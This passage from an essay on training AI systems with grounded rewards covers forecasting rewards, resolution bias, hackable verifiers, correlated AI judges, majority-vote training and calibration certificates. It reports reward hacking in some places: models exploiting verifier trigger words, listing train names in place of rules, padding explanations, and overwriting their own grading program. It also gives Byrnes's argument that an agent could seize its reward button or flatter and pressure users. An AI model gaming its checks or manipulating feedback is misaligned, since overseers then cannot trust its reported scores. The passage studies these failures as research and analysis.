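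This training has improved forecasts, but unevenly. Turtel and Franklin's team used questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Their best system, which combined seven forecasts, reduced the average Brier loss from 0.215 to 0.190. The market's prices scored 0.151, so training closed about two-fifths of the gap. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, training on about 10,000 questions raised a model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models it was tested against. On that scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions in an earlier tournament whose answer was yes, scores 22.3.

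One outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 0.7 beats a forecast of 0.6 by only 0.01 in squared error on average, while the difference on a single question is either +0.07 or −0.13. The expected advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Ye and colleagues get more training from each event by having the model forecast it on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. Their model's loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on questions that often had several possible answers. However, all forecasts for an event are scored against the same result, so a fluke affects all of them.

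*we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes training first on market prices, which fluctuate less than results, and then switching to results because prices introduce their own limits and biases. A price is a judgement people make before the event, so this is the switch Silver and Sutton recommend. It replaces systematic error with random error, which is usually worthwhile when there are thousands of questions.

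### Who decides what happened

Someone still has to determine whether the event occurred. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a Polymarket question about how many times Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally. Answering it meant transcribing a video and counting. The paper reports that people answered Polymarket questions correctly 98.2% of the time, compared with 89.3% for GPT-4o, an older model.

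Newer systems do better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents look up the answers to 1,499 questions, with a fourth to break any ties. An expert rechecked 100 of them and found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have cancelled because the necessary data never appeared.

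In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a separate language model to determine what had happened, and discarded cases it couldn't settle with high confidence. Training the forecaster on 5,120 questions with the logarithmic score reduced its Brier loss on questions written by people by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% would give a loss of 0.25, so the original model was hardly better than that. The model that determines outcomes isn't shown the forecasts, and the team infers that its mistakes add noise but give the forecaster nothing to influence.

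That is true only if the mistakes are random. Suppose the deciding model tends to treat an announced merger as a completed one. A forecaster can then score higher by learning to predict the verdict instead of the event, giving announced mergers a high chance of completion, even though neither model sees the other's output. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026) trains a model to predict whether the risks that companies list in their filings will come true, and it uses later disclosures to find out. This raises a similar worry about people, because if a company keeps quiet about a loss, the record may show that nothing happened.

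Forecasting also faces the problem of unobserved alternatives. A minister may want to know whether cutting a tax would reduce unemployment. If the government doesn't cut the tax, no outcome can answer the question. If it does, the later figures show what happened after the cut, but not what would have happened without it.

### Delay and missing outcomes

Training on real events has to wait for them to happen. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the wait to about a day. Each evening their system has a model forecast events due to be settled the next day, and the following evening it looks up the answers and updates the model. Three small models' forecasts generally improved over eight days of training. The models could search the web, including betting sites, so they may have improved partly by learning to find other people's forecasts.

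On average, 35.65% of the questions had no available answer when the system searched for one, and it dropped them. Dropping them does no harm if they resemble the others, but news that an event happened often appears sooner than confirmation that one didn't. Suppose 300 of 1,000 events happen, and the system finds answers for 90% of those and 55% of the rest. It keeps 270 events that happened and 385 that didn't, so 41% of the events in its training data happened, compared with a true rate of 30%. A model with a perfect score on these data would overestimate how likely events are to happen.

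Turtel and Franklin's team describes a related sampling bias. A question such as "Will the minister resign before July?" can close early only if the answer is yes, so a sample of questions that have closed by April will contain too many resignations. To avoid this, the team tested only on questions whose original closing date had already passed.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, considered it too slow to wait for events to happen, so they wrote roughly 50,000 questions from old news that the model was unlikely to know. The wording of a question written after the event may give away the answer. When they trained on questions without removing such hints, the model became worse at forecasting.

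### When to stop counting

Even with complete records, someone has to choose when to count the deaths. Suppose an operation kills 5 of every 100 patients at once, and afterwards 1 of the original 100 dies each year. With a drug, 3 of the original 100 die each year. After one year, 6 patients have died with the operation and 3 with the drug. After five years, the totals are 10 and 15. A learner would recommend the drug if rewarded for survival at one year, but the operation if rewarded for survival at five years.

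Prentice treats early mortality as a surrogate for overall mortality and works out when it is valid. Deaths in the first two years can stand in for all deaths only if the death rate after that no longer depends on the treatment. In this example it still does, with 1 death a year after the operation and 3 a year without it. The totals are equal at two and a half years, so the researchers would have to keep counting past that point to see fewer total deaths with the operation.

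## What happens to a signal when a learner is trained to raise it?

A learner trained to raise a signal drifts towards whatever the signal scores too highly. Because the learner responds to its rewards, it becomes a confounding factor in its own measurement. A weather station's thermometer doesn't have this problem. Sunlight can push its reading above the temperature of the air, but a meteorologist who fits a white shield can expect the shield to keep working, because the readings don't affect the sun.

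In the earlier example of a sleep tracker, someone who slept for 420 minutes and lay awake for 60 got a reading of 435. Suppose a health assistant sends this user to bed so early that they lie awake for 130 minutes and sleep for only 410. The reading becomes

0.95 × 410 + 0.60 × 130 ≈ 468,

so the assistant earns more for a worse night. A scientist studying sleep with the same tracker could correct for its average error. That correction stops working once an assistant trains on the readings, because lying awake in bed now pays.

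### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed in British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. This observation, known as Goodhart's law, has since become a general maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. The maxim doesn't specify how soon this happens or how much harm it does.

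In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a narrower definition, which Moya and colleagues use. A proxy reward is hackable if, for some pair of policies, the one with the higher expected proxy reward has the lower expected true reward. If the true reward is minutes of sleep, sending people to bed very early and letting them keep normal hours are such a pair. The definition covers policies that training might never reach, so most imperfect signals are hackable. Whether a particular training run goes wrong depends on which policies it reaches.

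Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of a model's answers at the start of training and 80% at the end. Meanwhile, the wrong share of the accepted answers grows from 10% to 50%. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the model's correct answers fall from

0.50 × 0.90 = 45% to 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%,

while a graph of the reward shows a rise of 30 points. The greater acceptance would have added 27 points of correct answers by itself (0.90 × 30), but the change in the mix took away 32 (0.80 × 40). If the wrong share had grown only to 40%, correct answers would have risen to 48%.

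### Random errors

A verifier that errs at random slows learning but usually doesn't change its direction. Because no style of answering makes an error more likely, a policy can raise its reward only by answering correctly more often, as long as correct answers earn more on average than wrong ones.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested this on programming problems. The model's best average score on the unit tests was 0.892 when both of the verifier's error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. At 50%, the verdicts contain no information about correctness, so the score most likely comes from what the model could already do. These are peak scores, nearly all from single runs, which makes the noisy verifiers look a little better than they were.

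Tolerance of noisy rewards also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 problems with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, and 75.9% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. Another Qwen model gained 21.4 points on the same problems from random rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason. Since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model, some of the reported tolerance may be specific to Qwen.

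### Errors that a learner can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always check, and built errors into the verifier. With an error-free verifier, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 85.6%. It still reached 82.2% when the verifier accepted a random half of the wrong answers, but fell to 0.6% when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python".

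The model learned to write something like Python code, rather than simply adding the rewarded word to its usual working, and it invented the output because it had nothing to run the code with. Rewarding the word "Certainly" did less harm. The model opened its answers with "Certainly!" and then did most of the sums properly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Once every answer earns the full reward, training has no differences within a group to reinforce, so improvement stops.

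Egashira and colleagues explain these results by how often a trigger appears at the start and whether it tends to accompany good or bad answers. They trained further models on 51 short phrases. "Reason step by" was common and tended to accompany bad answers, and rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt, with accuracy ending at 2%. "To the result" was equally common but tended to accompany good answers, and accuracy settled at 68%. "Let me verify" was rarer and tended to accompany bad answers, so it faded, and accuracy reached 89%. A different model that never wrote "python" during training was unaffected by that loophole.

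The policy also didn't exploit a "python" trigger that worked only half the time. A policy that gets 85% of the sums right averages a reward of 0.85 per answer, while one that writes "python" and gets every sum wrong averages only 0.5. This explains why the policy doesn't end up relying on the loophole, but not why it avoided the loophole early on, when only about a fifth of its answers were right.

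The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted answers close to the right one, whether above or below it, then narrowed it to accept near misses on one side only. The narrower verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, especially for the larger model, OLMo3-7B, apparently because the rewards pushed every estimate in the same direction. Wrongly rejecting answers was less harmful. When the verifier rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to do the sums in Chinese.

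Trigger words are artificial, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a loophole that a developer might easily leave open. Each task describes some trains and asks for a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only whether the answer gives each train the right direction. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

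Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model identically except for the verifier. The first copy's verifier used the original check. The second's renamed the trains before testing the answer, so that a real rule still worked but a list of names didn't. A gap between the scores on the two checks opened midway through the first copy's training and kept growing, but it stayed near zero for the second copy. Some lists from released models were written to look like rules, which Helff and colleagues take as a sign of pressure to conceal the trick. That inference is too strong, because a check that accepts a plain list gives no extra reward for disguising it.

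Arunkumar and colleagues found a different kind of loophole when they trained models to explain why a security policy allows or blocks an action. One of their verifiers rewarded explanations that cited enough facts to settle the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example it cited eight facts when three would have been enough. The verifier's average score ended at 0.940, while the true score, which penalizes padding, fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871.

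### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less damage from errors in tests that developers use. MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, which accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained small models on 250 of the tasks, rewarding some copies with the original tests and others with about 105 extra tests per task. In the model Zhang examined most closely, the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the extended tests did. On tasks kept out of training, the copies trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 points better.

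The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so Zhang infers that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. Zhang also checked all 2,821 suspect programs from this model and found that just under half were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as defective extra tests.

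The 0.20-point difference is weak evidence that leaky tests are harmless. Training raised scores on the held-out MBPP tasks by only 2 to 3 points with either set of tests, and the experiment could rule out only differences above 0.75 points, so the leaky tests might still have reduced the improvement by a quarter. The models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the main runs lasted 400 steps.

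Even so, this is far from a fall to 0.6%. The difference may depend on how many questions reward the same mistake. Writing "python" worked on every sum, whereas a wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP task usually fails the tests for the next. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this idea on a tiny model that multiplies single digits. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each of 64 questions. In one version each question had a different accepted mistake, and in another all 64 shared the same one. The verifier's error rate was identical in both.

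At the start, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when each question accepted a different mistake, but when all the questions accepted the same mistake, it ended at 16% on average. Because the questions share one set of parameters, a mistake that is rewarded on one question but not on the other 63 becomes less likely on all of them. If every question accepts the mistake, training on the other questions doesn't make it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own parameters, the number of questions that shared a mistake no longer mattered.

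The ten runs averaged 16% but ranged from 2% to 56%. With the largest training steps, even mistakes that were accepted on only one question became more common. Li and colleagues offer their account as a hypothesis about why earlier studies disagree, which seems the right level of confidence. It fits both results, since "python" was rewarded everywhere and the wrong MBPP programs varied widely. In the channel that supplied the most wrong programs, all 55 genuinely wrong ones were different.

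### When the wrong share grows

Moya and colleagues derive a general condition. They sort answers into correct ones, wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and rejected ones. For each group they take the average direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more likely. Call the directions c for correct, w for wrong but accepted, and n for rejected, and let q be the wrong share of accepted answers. This share grows exactly when

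(w − c) · (c − n) + q |w − c|² > 0.

Suppose training can adjust only the tidiness of the answers. On a ten-point scale, rejected answers average 2, correct ones 5 and accepted wrong ones 6. The first term is (6 − 5) × (5 − 2) = 3 and the second is q, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows, however small it was at first. Training makes answers tidier because tidy answers pass more often, and the accepted wrong answers are the tidiest. If the accepted wrong answers averaged 4 instead, the sum would be −3 + q, which is always negative, and their share would shrink.

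The second term is never negative and increases with q, because wrong answers that already earn much of the reward also get much of the reinforcement. Growth can therefore lead to further growth. But the directions also change as the model learns, so the condition may hold at one moment and fail at the next.

A growing wrong share reduces the number of correct answers only when the loss from the changing mix exceeds the gain from greater acceptance, as the 32-point loss exceeded the 27-point gain above. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, correct answers kept increasing when the wrong share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%.

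The derivation assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and that the verifier and the mix of questions stay fixed. It also assumes that the parameters move smoothly along the exact direction that raises expected reward. Real training takes finite steps based on samples, so the condition is exact only for this idealised process.

### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, find accepted errors from the training record alone, even though the record contains every question, answer, verdict and update. Two training runs with the same starting model, verifier and random choices produce the same record, even if their designers differ in what they count as correct. Every accepted program is correct in the first run, where the designers care only about the inputs that the tests cover, but some are wrong in the second, where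 the designers care about all inputs.

The model gives the same first answer in both runs, so it receives the same verdict and the same update. The second question therefore goes to the same model in both runs, and the same reasoning applies to every later question. Because the two records are identical, any alarm that goes off in the second run also goes off in the first, where there is nothing to find.

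By the same reasoning, even if developers know that some accepted answers are wrong, no algorithm using only the record is guaranteed to identify them more accurately than a coin toss. Such an algorithm also cannot guarantee to make wrong answers rarer without making correct ones rarer too, because an answer that is wrong under one standard may be correct under another.

This proof doesn't depend on the smooth updates assumed earlier, and it holds even if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers. It requires that the algorithm know nothing about the task beyond the verdicts. Someone who can do arithmetic may find many wrong sums by reading the answers, but only by using a second source of information about correctness. More verdicts from the same verifier don't help, just as more readings from the greenhouse sensor near a heater don't.

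### What audits add

In an audit, someone checks selected answers using an independent way of telling right from wrong. Each result rules out every standard of correctness that disagrees with it. Moya and colleagues use the results to find a parameter change that would make the audited wrong answers less likely, then remove the part that would affect how fast overall acceptance is growing. Since acceptance is unaffected, any probability the wrong answers lose goes to correct ones.

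One experiment tested this on a small language model that replaces the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which those two were right and earlier ones were wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted answer during training, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter, 95.2% were.

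A quarter was probably enough because the model kept making one kind of mistake, which any sample of audits would catch. A sample could easily miss a rare and dangerous mistake. The mathematical guarantee requires audits to cover all of the policy's accepted errors and assumes the auditors are right. Partial audits can still work if correcting the mistakes they find also discourages the ones they miss.

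Egashira and colleagues got a related result by switching between the faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten mostly rescued the runs that would have levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it at one step in two. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

Checking the verifier before training also helps. Zhang took 16 answers to each task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. That number predicted quite well which tasks would later reward suspect programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Arunkumar and colleagues used a similar check and a short pilot to predict whether a verifier would lead to padding, stalled learning, weaker learning or no harm, but they could not predict how much damage it would do. Li and colleagues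 recommend focusing on mistakes that the model repeats across many questions. In their experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

An audit has the same function as a reference standard in calibration, but its results go out of date faster, so auditors need to keep sampling from the current policy.

### Changing the measuring process

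In all these experiments, the learner found cases that the verifier got wrong, without changing the verifier itself. A learner with enough access can also change the measuring process. A greenhouse controller might warm the sensor while the plants stay cold, or alter the software that converts the sensor's resistance into degrees.

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an imaginary device, the delusion box, that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. They argued that an agent that maximises its observed reward would use the box to observe the highest reward, whatever was happening outside. In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some situations. Gupta and Joshi cite their finding that a few such situations can be enough to make an agent do almost as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues also showed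 that richer data can sometimes solve the problem. For instance, the agent may be able to learn the value of a situation from a source, such as an audit, that the corruption in that situation doesn't affect.

Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which language models could overwrite the program that graded them. In one, the model's first attempts failed and it stopped trying, but it later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate reached 99.9%, while it solved only 1.2% of the problems. This outcome isn't inevitable, since in another experiment only two of eight models learned to interfere through reinforcement learning alone.

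An altered reading still counts as a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense, because it comes from the environment and results from the learner's actions. Developers can often prevent a learner from accessing a grading program, but they can't prevent it from influencing a user who talks to it every day and whose opinion is the reward.

### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton propose letting users help decide the reward. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward as a number. If the user asks for help with Spanish, the network might base the reward on exam results. If the user later reports being dissatisfied, further training changes how the network selects and combines signals. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals below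 it. They suggest that a small amount of feedback could be enough to identify and correct misalignment, while the agent learns mostly on its own.

This would deal with some of the failures described so far. A user whose health assistant kept sending them to bed too early would soon complain, and the network could then give less weight to the tracker and more to how rested the user feels.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, objects that the proposal leaves the main problem unsolved. In his example, an agent earns a reward whenever someone presses a button. The agent will probably develop the goal of getting the button pressed, and will take control of the button if it can. A satisfaction score works like the button. An assistant can raise it by being useful, but also by flattering users, hiding bad news or pressuring them, and a more capable assistant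 will be better at all of these.

Byrnes adds that even a correct reward might not be enough. Such agents choose plans using a learned estimate of how good each plan is, and an estimate that matches the reward in familiar situations may not match it in new ones. This mismatch can also help the designers. An agent that has learned to value presses of the button won't necessarily value tampering with the wire behind it, because tampering has never earned it any reward. Byrnes thinks nobody has a good plan for solving the problem yet, but doesn't consider it impossible.

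Silver and Sutton suggest, as reported in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, that agents embedded in the real world could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust. They also expect practical constraints, such as the time that medical studies take, to slow reckless progress. Delay gives people a chance to correct a reward before it does much harm, but only where the agent has to wait for results, and an assistant can find out within seconds whether a compliment works.

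The audit experiments support them better, because they show that a fairly small amount of outside information can redirect training when the main signal is badly wrong. But that information was correct, and the learner couldn't influence it. User feedback only sometimes meets these conditions. People know whether they feel rested, but the study by Wen and colleagues showed how easily a trained model can persuade them of a wrong answer.

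Byrnes is therefore right about the proposal as written, because it makes the whole system maximise user feedback. Silver and Sutton could repair part of it by having someone other than the user check the results. A pupil who has learned to say *la problema* from a charming tutor will give the tutor five stars, but an examiner who interviews a few pupils each term would hear the mistake.

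## Can agreement among signals replace an outside check?

Human examiners cost money, so the makers of a Spanish tutor might prefer to have several AI judges mark the pupils' sentences, and trust any mark they agree on. Coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, offers some support for this, since people built reliable thermometers by comparing unreliable ones. But a novel can be coherent without being true, so whether the judges' agreement can be trusted depends on why they agree.

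### How much a second vote adds

Suppose two judges each mark 10% of sentences wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of sentences and both wrong on 1%, so about 1.2% of their agreed marks are wrong. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no association and 1 means that they always err together. The share of sentences that both get wrong is

0.1² + 0.44 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 5%,

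and about 5.5% of the agreed marks are wrong. Agreement is still better evidence than one judge's mark, but most of the benefit of independence has gone.

The same reasoning works for larger panels. If n judges' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Independent judges would give σ²/n, so the panel carries as much information as

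n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This is its effective number of votes. However many judges join, it can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 when ρ is 0.44. Extra judges can't average out an error they share, just as extra readings from the greenhouse sensor couldn't remove the effect of the heater.

### Nine judges with two votes

Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier AI judges provide about two effective votes. Setting 9 / (1 + 8ρ) equal to 2, where ρ is the correlation between judges, gives ρ of about 0.44.

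*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. In a separate test, where the models chose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44, equivalent to 1.99 votes.

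On the sentence pairs, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority of simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Kohli found that question difficulty, which can lead everybody to make errors on the same questions, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Some of the shared "errors" may also be defensible readings that most people didn't choose, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the second test had fixed right answers and gave a similar correlation.

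Using judges from different developers barely lowered their correlation, which averaged 0.389, compared with about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Newer models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of judges on 400 pairs of answers. The open-weight judges, whose parameters are public, were much smaller models.

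| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The full panel has the most effective votes because the correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. But the panel was less accurate than the first three judges alone, since the models that added independence were also much worse at the task.

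A low average correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues simulated failures concentrated among judges that tend to favour an answer because of where it appears on the page. As these failures became more common, the majority vote became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

Adding a judge of a different design may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Of 83 questions that Jev confidently got wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer on 82. Some of the reference labels for these questions may be wrong, though, so some of the apparent shared errors may be correct answers.

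### Training on the majority vote

Some developers use agreement itself as the reward. The model answers a question many times, its most common answer becomes the label, and every response with that answer earns a 1. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 37% of these labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. A wrong label can still produce a correct reward. For example, if the right answer is 7 and the most common answer is 12, a response of 30 earns nothing, as it should. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%.

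He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small Qwen model this way on about 17,000 problems. At first it matched or beat a copy trained on the correct answers. Then its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed. One reward multiplied together the probabilities the model gave to each piece of its text. Because those probabilities are below 1, each extra piece lowered the reward, and the answers became too short. Other rewards favored low average uncertainty, and the model padded its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict.

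He and colleagues explain the collapse with a formula. If a share p of the model's responses give the majority answer, training fully on that reward changes the share to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A rival answer that starts at 35% falls to 4%, even if it is the correct one, because correctness doesn't appear in the formula. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, and the proof assumes that the majority answer never changes. In an experiment with a confidence reward, the model trained on 25 problems one at a time, and on 22 of them it only became surer of its initial answer, right or wrong.

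Training on 128 problems or fewer didn't cause a collapse within 600 steps. Competition scores improved even when the model trained on 32 problems for which nearly all its majority answers were wrong. Learning those answers can't explain the improvement. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give its majority answer more consistently, which helps on other problems, where that answer is right.

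### Gains from random rewards

In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, not much less than the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the gain from random rewards to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of a response. It argues that this limit favours habits the model already has, even when the reward carries no information. According to Gupta and Joshi, the habit in this case was reasoning in the style of computer code.

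Another explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems from a set published later. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic. Only correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

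Part of the gain may also come from a low baseline score. Wu and colleagues found that much of it disappeared when they tested the untrained model without its usual chat format. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team report that a "spurious" prompt improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least outperform the original model with ordinary prompting.

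The dispute isn't settled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards in other model families, and argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats any question that the model got right only after training as leaked, so it can't show that leakage caused the improvement. The arithmetic test by Wu and colleagues is better evidence, although sums differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new.

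Contamination also weakens the case for majority voting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 20% of the 2024 competition problems on which its score had risen to 40.2%. To show that the votes supplied useful information, developers would need to compare them with random rewards on problems written after the model was trained.

### What logic can show without labels

Logical consistency is a stricter kind of agreement than a majority vote, because the laws of probability hold whatever the answers are. Suppose a model always gives a probability of 0.8 that an article is about sport and, when asked separately, 0.8 that it is not. If a share f of the articles are about sport, the two answers differ from the true frequencies by |0.8 − f| and |0.8 − (1 − f)|. These errors add up to at least 0.6 whatever f is, so we can tell without reading any of the articles that their average is at least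 0.3.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, extends the idea to larger sets of related questions. Each certificate is a lower bound, computed without labels, on calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Kato tested four models on two sets of texts, but didn't collect data for one of the eight combinations because it had failed a pilot test. All seven planned certificates were positive, from 0.029 to 0.194. They were between about half and nine tenths of the errors Kato estimated with labels.

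A certificate doesn't show which answer is wrong. If 80% of the articles are about sport, the model's first answer is perfect and its second is far off. If 20% are, the reverse is true.

Inconsistent forecasts can also be well calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster gives rain a probability of 1 on rainy days and 0 on dry ones, but gives dry weather a probability of ½ every day. The two probabilities never add up to 1, yet each matches the frequencies, because the rain forecasts are always right and half of the days are dry.

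A certificate of zero means only that the test found no inconsistency. If 20% of the articles are about sport, the model that always answers 0.8 has an average error of 0.3. Suppose a developer trains it to be consistent, and it learns to answer 0.5 to both questions. The certificate drops to zero, but each answer is now wrong by 0.3, so the average error hasn't changed.

### Signals with different causes of error

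Agreement among measurements of Avogadro's constant was much stronger evidence, mainly because different things could go wrong with each method. Different methods are also unlikely to produce the same number by accident, whereas two judges who pick one of two answers at random will agree half the time. Physicists also had theories of how their instruments worked, so they could work out which mistakes two methods might share, such as an error in Stokes's law.

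Two training signals are independent in this sense only if their errors have different causes. Separate makers and separate training data would help, since two judges trained on the same texts may share a misconception. Kohli's results show that separate makers aren't enough.

If two signals are used for training, their errors must also be hard to produce together, because a learner can exploit the weaknesses of both at once. Suppose a health assistant is rewarded for the hours of sleep recorded by a tracker plus the user's score on a reaction test the next morning. The tracker can count lying awake in bed as sleep, and coffee can raise the test score. These errors have different causes, so in ordinary use they would rarely occur together. But an assistant trained to maximize the sum could recommend both going to bed early and drinking strong coffee before the test, which could raise both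 signals even if the user slept no better.

The closest practical examples combine a majority vote with a different kind of check. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a tool-running verifier was used to weight the votes. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier accepted were correct, yet the weighted votes beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Discarding every answer the verifier rejected made results worse. This supports the coherentist idea, because two poor signals together did better than the vote alone. Another experiment did use an outside check, the Lean proof checker, and rewarded the majority answer only if Lean accepted a proof of it. For all three models tested, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers on average over nine benchmarks, with scores of 35.40 and 35.56 in one case.

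Apparently nobody has shown that several training signals meet all these conditions and then successfully trained a model on their agreement alone. Kohli leaves open whether different model architectures, specialist training, or panels that include people could provide enough independence.

Finding out whether signals share errors would itself take outside information. Physicists could argue from theory that two instruments had different weaknesses, but there is no comparable theory of AI judges, so Kohli and Hossain's team had to count shared errors by comparing the judges' answers with trusted labels. Hossain and colleagues use about 100 trusted examples to choose how to combine a panel's votes, and recommend repeating the check whenever the judges or the task change.

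## Can a signal be the goal itself?

Auditors check a signal against something outside it, such as an expert's verdict or a recording of brain activity. If the designers wanted only what the signal reports, auditors would have nothing to check it against. Such a signal couldn't be a proxy, because there would be no separate goal for it to stand in for.

### Concepts as operations

Percy Bridgman, the physicist who built the high-pressure gauges, came close to claiming this for every quantity in physics. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", by which he mostly meant the operations people use to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) links this view, called operationalism, partly to Bridgman's gauges and partly to Einstein. Einstein had asked how anyone could tell whether two distant events happened at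 the same time, an idea physicists had assumed they understood.

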